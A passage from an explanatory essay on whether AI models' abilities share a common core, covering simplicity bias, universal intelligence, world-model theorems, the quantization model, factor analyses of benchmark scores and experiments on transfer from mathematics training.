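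Language models showed the same bias. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula grew longer. The bias was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in the smallest. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple repeating patterns far more often than chance would.

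Wolpert had objected that attempts to refute his theorems with algorithmic complexity merely assume that simple problems are more likely. That is a fair criticism of a purely mathematical refutation, but Goldblum and colleagues measured the complexity of actual datasets, and the assumption holds for those datasets.

Their result explains why one *kind* of network can learn many different things, but it doesn't imply that those things are related. The convolutional networks for clicks and for delays had separate weights. In Chollet's terms, the experiment concerns the learner, not the skill programs it produces. In complexity theory, two tasks A and B share structure if K(A, B), the length of the shortest program that produces both, is well below K(A) + K(B). Two tasks can both be simple without meeting this condition. For example, the rules of chess and a timetable of high tides each fit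 into a short program, but a program for both would hardly be shorter than the two programs combined.

A network may also be unable to use the simplest solution. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer, the design behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each input. Many short algorithms need more steps on harder inputs, so a transformer can't run them in one pass, and on some problems it learns shortcuts that generalise poorly. It can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, up to the length of text it can handle.

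### One method for every task

The same measure of simplicity gives a formal ideal of general intelligence. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the "universal intelligence" of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, the sum covers all such environments, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts about a million times as much as one that needs 30 bits. The no-free-lunch theorems assume a uniform average, so they don't apply to this formula.

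Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition because no finite system could perform strongly in so many environments. The weighting partly addresses this objection, since an agent can fail in nearly all complicated environments and lose little of its score. But the weighting depends on the choice of programming language, because a task that is short to describe in one language may be long in another. The formula scores an agent only by its rewards, so two agents could have the same universal intelligence even if they work completely differently inside.

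Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, illustrates the difference between a short definition and a compact way of thinking. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the best expected result. It has the highest possible universal intelligence and its definition fits on one line, but no computer can run it. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an online essay, argues that AIXI is not compact in the relevant sense. It calls general intelligence compact if there are efficient methods that work across real-world problems and are not themselves collections of narrower methods. The rival hypothesis is that general intelligence must consist of many narrow methods and some way of selecting, combining or creating them.

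These hypotheses correspond roughly to the common core and the patchwork view. If intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one field should reliably improve it in others, whereas an ensemble would have to learn each field separately. The essay's evidence for an ensemble comes mainly from the human brain. Some people with brain damage can recognise objects but not faces, and a much rarer condition leaves people able to recognise faces but not objects. Babies of six months tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. This would be surprising if babies had a general method for faces, and even more so if they had one for everything.

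The essay also gives evidence on the other side: in people born blind, the brain region that normally handles sight takes on other work, such as reading braille. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if a general learning process produces specialised machinery. However, the ensemble hypothesis, as the essay states it, also allows for this, because a system may generate new narrow methods as it needs them. As with Hanson's toolbox, the dispute is then about how much of the work the generator does, which no definition can settle.

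### When sharing saves space

A more direct argument for shared structure is that a network has a limited number of weights, and it can fit more skills into them if it stores what the skills have in common only once.

Suppose ten tasks all need the same routine, which takes up 100 units of capacity, and each task also needs 20 units of its own. If a network stores everything separately, the total is 10 × (100 + 20) = 1,200 units. If it stores the routine once and uses 5 units to connect each task to it, the total is 100 + 10 × (20 + 5) = 350. A network with 500 units could learn only four of the tasks separately, but by sharing the routine it could learn all ten and six more like them.

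With n tasks, a routine of size R and a connection cost of c, sharing saves (n − 1)R − nc units. In the example, it pays as long as each connection costs less than 90. The saving depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | Separate storage | Shared storage |
|---|---|---|
| One routine for all ten tasks, connections cost 5 | 1,200 | 350 |
| One routine for all ten tasks, connections cost 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
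| A different routine for every task, connections cost 5 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| One routine for five tasks and another for the other five, connections cost 5 | 1,200 | 450 |

Connecting tasks to a shared routine could take a lot of computation if the tasks present their information in very different forms. The routine for working out the consequences of a supposition might be the same in chess and contract law, but the network would still have to translate a position or a clause into terms the routine can use. If that translation takes most of the computation, the network gains little by sharing the rest.

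The last row matters most for the common core. Two routines, each serving five tasks, save 750 of the 850 units that a single routine would save. So pressure to save space can push a network strongly towards sharing routines within families of similar tasks, but only weakly from there towards one routine for everything. This supports the shared-mechanism version of the claim for tasks that have a routine in common, but gives much less reason to expect a common core.

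A network may also have so much capacity that saving it brings no benefit. A network with 5,000 units can hold either arrangement, and if both give the same outputs, they have the same loss. Nothing then directly steers gradient descent towards the compact one, unless developers add something such as a penalty for large weights. But spare capacity doesn't seem to remove the bias towards simplicity, since the largest GPT-3 model showed a stronger bias than the smallest. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that a network's design makes solutions that generalise well occupy a greater share of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to find them. This is encouraging for the argument, but they measured the simplicity of GPT-3's outputs, and a network could produce simple outputs with a great deal of duplicated machinery.

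### What a competent agent must know

Another argument is that an agent able to reach many different goals in an environment must presumably know how that environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions to choose from. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent doesn't act at random. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that its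 choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.02 for depth 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a faulty button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time. We give it a goal that it can meet in two ways: step left and then have the door open on at most k of the next 100 presses, or step right and then have it open on more than k. If k is 50, a competent robot steps right, and if k is 90, it steps left. Its choice will switch at a value of k close to 70, so an observer can estimate the probability from its choices. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can reconstruct the environment's rules without looking inside the robot.

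The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can do its job perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the environment's rules fairly accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and environments they can only partly see, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

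The theorem applies whatever the agent is made of, so it doesn't imply that every general agent has a single model of the world at its centre. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the conditions, and we could extract a model from it with the same bets. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem is therefore compatible with the patchwork view, provided the patchwork performs well enough.

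It also does not connect unrelated domains. If an environment has a chessboard in one room and a chemistry bench in the next, an agent that can reach any goal in either room must encode the rules of both. But the two sets of rules may have nothing in common, and an agent trained only on the chessboard does not need to know anything about the bench. A "world model" in this sense can be a collection of separate models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that, in practice, different models may represent different components of the world at different levels of abstraction.

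The theorem gives some support for transfer within a single environment. The proof needs the agent to manage only n fairly simple goals, and the rules those goals reveal are in principle enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Training on a few well-chosen tasks could therefore give a system the knowledge for many tasks it never practised, though the theorem doesn't show that the system can use it. Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing which of two linked features of its surroundings causes the other, which it would need to know if someone altered one of them.

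### Many skills, learned in order

The most developed theory on the patchwork side is the quantization model, in which a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge and skill, starting with those that are useful most often. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* tests this theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a different set of three positions in a 100-digit string contained an odd or even number of 1s. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. As the network or the amount of data grew, performance on any one subtask stayed poor and then improved abruptly, while the average over all 500 improved smoothly, as the theory predicts.

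The evidence from language was less clear. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, predictions of a given word fragment sometimes improved sharply at one size, but more often improved at several. Michaud and his colleagues took this to mean that most predictions draw on many pieces, though they acknowledged that the underlying learning might be gradual. They also grouped 10,000 predictions by the changes in the weights that would improve them, assuming that predictions improved by similar changes use the same parts of the network. One group consisted of predictions that continued numbered sequences. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell roughly as a power law with exponent −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result neither confirms the theory nor counts much against it.

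Later work has mostly kept the idea of separate skills but questioned whether they are independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how performance improves with network size, but usually underestimates how fast it improves with training steps. A "Domino" model, in which skills are learned in sequence, seems closer to published results on training steps, though it doesn't fit everything either. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model simply adds up the contributions of separate skills, leaving out how skills depend on and combine with one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites 2025 work by Michaud and others in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If so, some skills are hard to learn alone, and skills shouldn't be treated as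 entirely separate.

The pieces may not be indivisible either, since an ability that appears suddenly may have been learned gradually. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually built up useful internal features while their scores stayed poor, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. Still, the model has been useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how the benefit of a larger network depends on the amount of distinct data available, a trade-off the original version left out.

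The model also gives a reason to expect shared structure even in a network with unlimited room, because a shared routine is useful more often and so should be learned earlier. Suppose a network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a routine, and each of the ten tasks in the storage example makes up one in a thousand of its training examples. The network then needs a million training examples to learn a separate copy of the routine for one task, but only 100,000 if all ten tasks train the same copy. This works only if examples from different tasks change the same weights in the same direction, which the theory assumes but doesn't explain.

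We can't infer from a smooth curve how connected the skills are. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* models a network's training data using percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies when scattered patches join up. In this model, the data form either one dominant connected structure or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and both lead to the same kind of smooth improvement. Which of the two describes human writing, or the world, is an empirical question. Whether there is a common core is also an empirical question, because each of these theories assumes a structure for the tasks and so can't show that most hard tasks share one routine.

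Scores on different tasks can correlate without shared structure. In the quantization model, a larger network has all the pieces of a smaller one, plus others. If we test networks of many sizes on arithmetic, translation and chess, the larger ones will tend to do better at all three, even if no piece serves more than one of them.

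## Why do AI test scores rise and fall together?

Language models that do well on one benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, usually do well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the order is the same and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

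The weakest version of the clustering claim, that scores correlate across tests, is therefore true of current models. The cause is much less clear. A common core would produce the correlation, but so would several other things. Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for more than a century.

### How one number can summarise many tests

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, even when the tests looked quite different. He proposed that a single quantity, g or general intelligence, affected performance on all of them. Later researchers found the same pattern in many cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and cites similar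 findings in orangutans, dogs and deer.

Principal component analysis is the simplest way to measure how far one number can stand in for many scores. The analyst first rescales every test so that all have the same average and spread. A computer then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next. This is the first principal component, and its share of the total variation, or variance, shows how much of the table it summarises. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component weights them equally and its share is

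[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

If every pair among ten tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 55 per cent of the variance. With five such tests the share is 60 per cent, and with two it is 75 per cent, so a larger share may only mean that the analyst used fewer tests.

Factor analysis starts from an explicit model of where scores come from. In the simplest version, the score on test j is

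x_j = λ_j g + e_j

where g is the test-taker's level on an unobserved common factor, λ_j is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on that factor), and e_j is everything peculiar to the test. Two tests i and j then correlate at λ_i × λ_j. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, each loading is about 0.71 and the factor explains 50 per cent of the variance. The first component takes 5 points more because it also absorbs some of what is peculiar to each test.

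Neither method can show that g is a real capacity. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a single capacity that makes people do well or badly. Anyone can compute the summary from a table of positively correlated scores, but showing that one capacity causes the correlations takes other evidence.

### What researchers found in language models

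An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but three factors gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension (33 per cent of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31 per cent), and reasoning (17 per cent). The factors were moderately correlated with one another, and all three rose with model size. Models given instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which would be odd if one ability governed everything. However, 29 models are very few for such an analysis, and the statistical fit was poor.

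Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, but many were near-copies, so they cut the sample to 591, partly by comparing names and sizes. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. A general factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance in scores, and a smaller factor combined reading with specialised knowledge, so the scores did not divide into the four expected groups. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had been taught.

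The number of factors depends heavily on the analyst's choices. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, partly because they wanted enough factors to cover 85 per cent of the variance. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated. Their result does not contradict the finding of one general factor, because factors work like the axes on a map. Turning the axes changes the towns' coordinates without moving the towns. Similarly, an analyst who turns each factor towards a cluster of tests will spread a general factor across the clusters. The clusters did not follow subject matter. Tests on news paraphrases and legal contracts loaded on the same factor, while two question-answering tests, on graduate science and trivia, loaded on different ones.

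Recent studies mostly report one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It used parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in random data of the same size. One factor remained. It explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

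The same researchers then gave ten models tests adapted from clinical psychology. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns, correlated at only 0.09. Correlations from so few models are very uncertain, but the low one is a reminder that a general factor describes only the tests used to derive it.

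Epoch AI has probably used the widest range of tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model, and this score predicts the individual results well. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the underlying data, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and weighted the benchmarks positively and fairly evenly. That is less than the 75 per cent Haznitrama and colleagues found, but Epoch AI's benchmarks include video games, computer-aided design and operating a desktop computer. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

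### How much is due to progress over time?

These samples mix old and new models, which raises the correlations. One benchmark that Epoch AI cites as an example has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The newer model would score higher on almost any test, whatever it measured.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the entries were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five main tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained 47 per cent of the variance in school arithmetic and 72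 per cent in graduate-level science, so those two tests would have correlated at about 0.58 even if release date were all that connected them.

After he removed the trend, the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance, and all ten pairs of tests remained positively correlated, at 0.71 on average. So a model that scores well for its release date in one field usually does so in the others. General progress explains a good part of the correlation between tests, but far from all of it.

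Krakauer also thinks the general factor has been weakening. It explained 92 per cent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven from the following half-year. Within such short periods, there is hardly any time trend to remove. He attributes the fall to laboratories specialising instead of following the same recipe. In an analysis of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64 per cent after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. A second component seemed to separate deep search from broad recall. But this last period contained only four models, too few for a significance test, and Krakauer treats the second component as only suggestive.

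Even the earlier fall in correlations could have happened because the leading models were approaching full marks on the older tests. When scores bunch together near the maximum, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers the correlations whether or not any models have specialised.

Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs between abilities is weaker still. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concluded that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone would produce this result. All five tests had nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. Each model's remainders then have to add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation between tests to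 about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two families of related skills beneath the general factor.

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman's inference that correlated scores have a single cause. His sampling model produces a general factor from unrelated abilities.

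Suppose there are 1,000 separate abilities, and each model has or lacks each of them independently, as if by the toss of a coin. Every test uses a random 500, and a model's score is the number of these that it has. Any two tests will have about 250 abilities in common. Their correlation is the number of shared abilities divided by the number that each test uses:

250 / 500 = 0.5

With ten such tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 per cent, of the variance. Yet this example has no core ability. On average, only one of the 1,000 abilities is used in all ten tests, and it adds no more to a score than any other ability the test uses.

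A single general factor with a loading of 0.71 on every test would produce the same correlations. Analyzing the correlations therefore can't distinguish Spearman's explanation from Thomson's in this case, however many test-takers there are.

The figures for language models are higher than 0.5, which makes Thomson's model less plausible. If each test uses a fraction p of all abilities, two tests correlate at p. To match the factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found, each benchmark would have to use about three quarters of all the abilities used across the benchmarks. Krakauer's average correlation, 0.71 after he removed the trend, would require nearly as many. This seems a lot for tests of skills as different as programming and general knowledge.

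Thomson's model is also partly compatible with the clustering hypothesis. An ability that serves half of all tests is a shared mechanism in the sense used here, even if it is one of hundreds. So the model offers an alternative to a common core but still relies on shared structure. It fits Hanson's picture of a mind as a large toolbox rather well.

### Correlation without any overlap

Thomson assumed that having one ability made a test-taker no more likely to have another. This is almost certainly false for language models, because some networks are larger than others and are trained with more data and computing power. If two tests require entirely different abilities, but each correlates at 0.8 with the resources used to train a model, the tests will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Differences in resources alone can therefore produce correlations as high as those in several of these studies.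 Combined with a moderate overlap in abilities, they could also account for the higher correlations.

Size has a large effect on test scores. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the other two factors at about 0.5. Their largest model had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Human brains differ far less in size, so the larger general factor in AI doesn't show that language models have more unified minds than people do. Two networks of equal size may also differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training, which would raise or lower many scores together.

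Another frequent explanation is that language models learn from much the same internet text, which Krakauer mentions as a way for correlations to arise without a shared mechanism. This can't be the whole explanation, because correlations come from differences between models. If every model had learned the same material equally well, all their scores would be higher, but the scores would not rise and fall together. Shared data could correlate the scores only if some models learned more of it than others, which would happen mainly because they were larger or better trained.

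Skills may also help one another grow. In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this explanation, called mutualism, for the human general factor. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing some history makes the next book easier. Abilities that began separately then become correlated by adulthood, even though no single ability caused the rest. The equivalent in a neural network would be a kind of transfer, in which learning one skill helps it learn another. Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. In this theory, each test uses many mental processes, and some of them, such as keeping attention on a goal, are needed in a wide range of tests.

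These explanations support different versions of the clustering claim. Overlapping processes are shared mechanisms, while mutualism implies transfer, in which gains in one ability improve others. If money and size explain the whole correlation, there need not be any shared mechanisms or transfer. All of these causes may also operate at once, and a correlation alone can't show how much each contributes.

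### Deep and contingent worlds

Another cause is how AI companies choose what to improve. Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at superficially unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together in this world because developers work on all of these abilities to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

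AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. But early large language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks after learning only to predict fairly unselected web text, which looks more like a deep world. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

The best clue in Epoch AI's data to why scores rise and fall together is the second principal component. It gave positive weights to tests of agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer) and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's analyst could not make sense of this combination until a colleague recognised it as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five models that scored highest on the component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from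 OpenAI.

Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents, and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics as well. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, though the component is only borderline significant by parallel analysis. The component counts against the most extreme deep world, in which developers could not give a model a lasting profile of strengths and weaknesses, but it is compatible with a large common ability that companies adjust in different directions. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, because they would hardly need such data if one ability governed everything. It concedes that training on this data might still improve performance on other tasks.

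*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) separates two ideas that the word "intelligence" tends to merge. It defines generality as good average performance over a range of tasks, and realism as the belief that a hidden trait explains this performance. In the paper's example, an engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can improve its average performance in the three games without assuming it has an "athletic intelligence". We can therefore measure generality without assuming a common ability, but the finished robot might still have one. It might well use the same machinery in every game to predict where the ball or shuttlecock will go.

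### Comparing the statistical models

Two studies have fitted rival statistical models to the same public leaderboard. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the general factor in earlier work measured only the size of the AI models. The data were the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 kinds of problem, including detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and recognising a shape from the code that draws it.

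The scores correlated at 0.64 on average. Kearns then fitted a curve to each task to predict the score from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, three quarters of the original. The number of parameters therefore does not explain most of the correlation, although the adjustment could not remove differences in the amount and quality of training.

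Kearns also compared four versions of factor analysis. Two assumed that scores rise in a straight line with ability. The other two used an S-shaped curve, which is more realistic because a score can't go above 100 per cent or, on a multiple-choice test, far below the level of guessing. One version of each kind included model size as an influence on the factors. In the straight-line version without size, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. In the S-shaped version with size, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by scale.

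This conclusion goes beyond the results. The S-shaped version *without* size gave almost the same division (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the dominant factor split because of the change of curve, not the allowance for size. The factors could also correlate with one another, so there may still be a general factor behind them. Kearns then used the new model to predict the best systems' scores on a task from those of the weaker ones. It beat an older method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily have been due to chance.

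*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions. The data covered more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the leaderboard. The table shows how badly each structure fitted the correlations between questions, and its average error in predicting answers that the researchers had held back. Lower is better in both columns.

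| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent abilities | Each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | All benchmarks measure the same thing | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability acts through one narrower ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Related abilities | Each benchmark has its own ability, and these are correlated | 0.05 | 0.35 |
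| General plus specific | A general ability, and a separate specific ability for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| General plus related specific | The same, but the specific abilities may be correlated | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The structure with independent abilities fitted the correlations worst, so the benchmarks have something in common. The most flexible structure fitted them best but predicted new answers poorly, which suggests it had fitted noise in the data. Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure in which a general ability and a specific one for each benchmark both affect answers directly. The hierarchy, in which the general ability affects answers through narrower ones, did nearly as well.

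As a check, they assigned questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. The flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmark names only partly describe what the questions share beyond the general factor.

The general factor rose strongly and reliably with model size. Most of the specific factors barely changed with size, but the factor for a test of broad knowledge was an exception. The factor for following instructions depended mainly on how developers had refined a model, and some refinements that raised it were associated with lower scores on a factor for reasoning about stories. Burnell and colleagues had found something similar when they compared instruction-tuned models with others. Developers can evidently move some abilities in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if the scores all reflect a single ability.

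Both studies found factors that grow with model size. Kearns takes this as a reason to doubt that the general factor is an ability, while Hardy and colleagues take it as evidence that larger models have more of a real general capability. Leaderboard scores can't show which interpretation is right, because a larger network would score higher across the tests whether it had a better common core or, as in the quantization model, just more separate skills. If the common core does improve with size, adjusting for size removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

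The samples also provide less evidence than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few original models. Thousands of these variants can provide plenty of evidence about those few families but little about all the networks that training might produce, which the clustering claim covers.

### What would a decisive test look like?

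Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions no model has seen, and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension, as they should in a deep world. The idea is sound, but nobody outside the laboratories knows what the models saw in training, so it is hard to tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark. Even if the scores did follow the general dimension, this would not rule out Thomson's explanation, because the new test might use many of the same small abilities as the old ones.

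A better test would change one ability on purpose. Psychologists can't bring up hundreds of children on different amounts of mathematics and keep everything else equal, but AI researchers can do roughly that with networks. They could train many networks of the same size and design on the same general text, then give half of them extra mathematics and the other half an equal amount of some unrelated material. The explanations predict different results on a distant task such as translation:

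| Why the scores correlate | Expected effect of the extra mathematics |
|---|---|
| One common ability | Translation and most other hard tasks improve |
| Many overlapping abilities | Each task improves according to how many abilities it shares with mathematics |
| Skills that help one another grow | Related skills become easier to learn later, even if their scores do not rise at once |
| Differences in size and spending | Only mathematics improves |
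| Developers who work on everything at once | Only mathematics improves |

If only mathematics improved, that would be strong evidence against a deep world, although the training might have been too easy or too uniform to improve the common ability. A broad improvement would show that the last two explanations are incomplete. But it could still come from either one common ability or hundreds of overlapping ones, if mathematics used most of them. To distinguish between these, researchers would also have to find out which parts of the network had changed, and whether every task that improved relied on the same parts.

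## Does training on one kind of task improve others?

Several research groups have run smaller versions of this experiment. They train a network further on one kind of task and retest it on others. This is better evidence than a correlation between scores, because the network's size and its makers' budget stay the same and only the training changes.

Near transfer is improvement on tasks that resemble the practised ones, for example when training on easy purchases in a simulated shop helps with difficult purchases in the same shop. Far transfer is improvement on tasks with a different subject and different rules, for example when training on noughts and crosses helps with algebra. If a network learns separate skills, it should show plenty of near transfer but little far transfer, while a network whose capabilities come from one shared structure should show both.

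An improvement on the second task may have causes other than shared structure. Any extra training might have helped, so the comparison network should be trained on something else with the same amount of computation. The test questions may have leaked into the training data. The network may also have learned only how to format its answers. Automatic graders often look for the answer in a particular place, such as inside a box, and a correct answer written elsewhere gets no credit. Practice in any subject can teach a network to use the box or to reason longer before answering, which helps with many kinds of problem.

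*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested on school word problems. Training raised the score on these problems from 83 to 88 per cent. The original model already put its answers in the right form, so the improvement was probably in reasoning rather than in formatting. However, this is near transfer, from one part of mathematics to another.

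### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training a model on mathematics improves its other abilities. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model, in two ways on the same set of mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives some of the scores.

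| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The model learned competition mathematics about equally well through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned version became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 models that other developers had trained. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's representations less than fine-tuning did. The words whose probabilities it changed most included connecting words such as "but" and "so". Fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

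The researchers measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the result was 80 per cent on other reasoning tasks and 29 per cent on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the first figure comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511 per cent, against about 35 per cent in science and 37 per cent in programming. Without the planning test, the figure would be roughly 15 per cent. A second fine-tuned model, which had learned from shorter solutions and hardly improved at competition mathematics, also reached 69.3 in planning, so the original model probably did badly there because it didn't answer in the expected form. The gain in programming is stronger evidence of transfer, since both fine-tuned models did worse on that test than the original model.

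In a later experiment, the effects of training on other tasks depended on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 problems from the same collection. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger Qwen model made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's reinforcement learning helped with programming, but not with everything else.

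Google had already trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had only been through its first stage of training and could improve more by learning how to answer. This difference might explain why Gemma gained less, but not why it got worse. If training on mathematics strengthened a core ability that every capable network shares, we would expect both models to improve on the other tasks.

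### Six subjects compared

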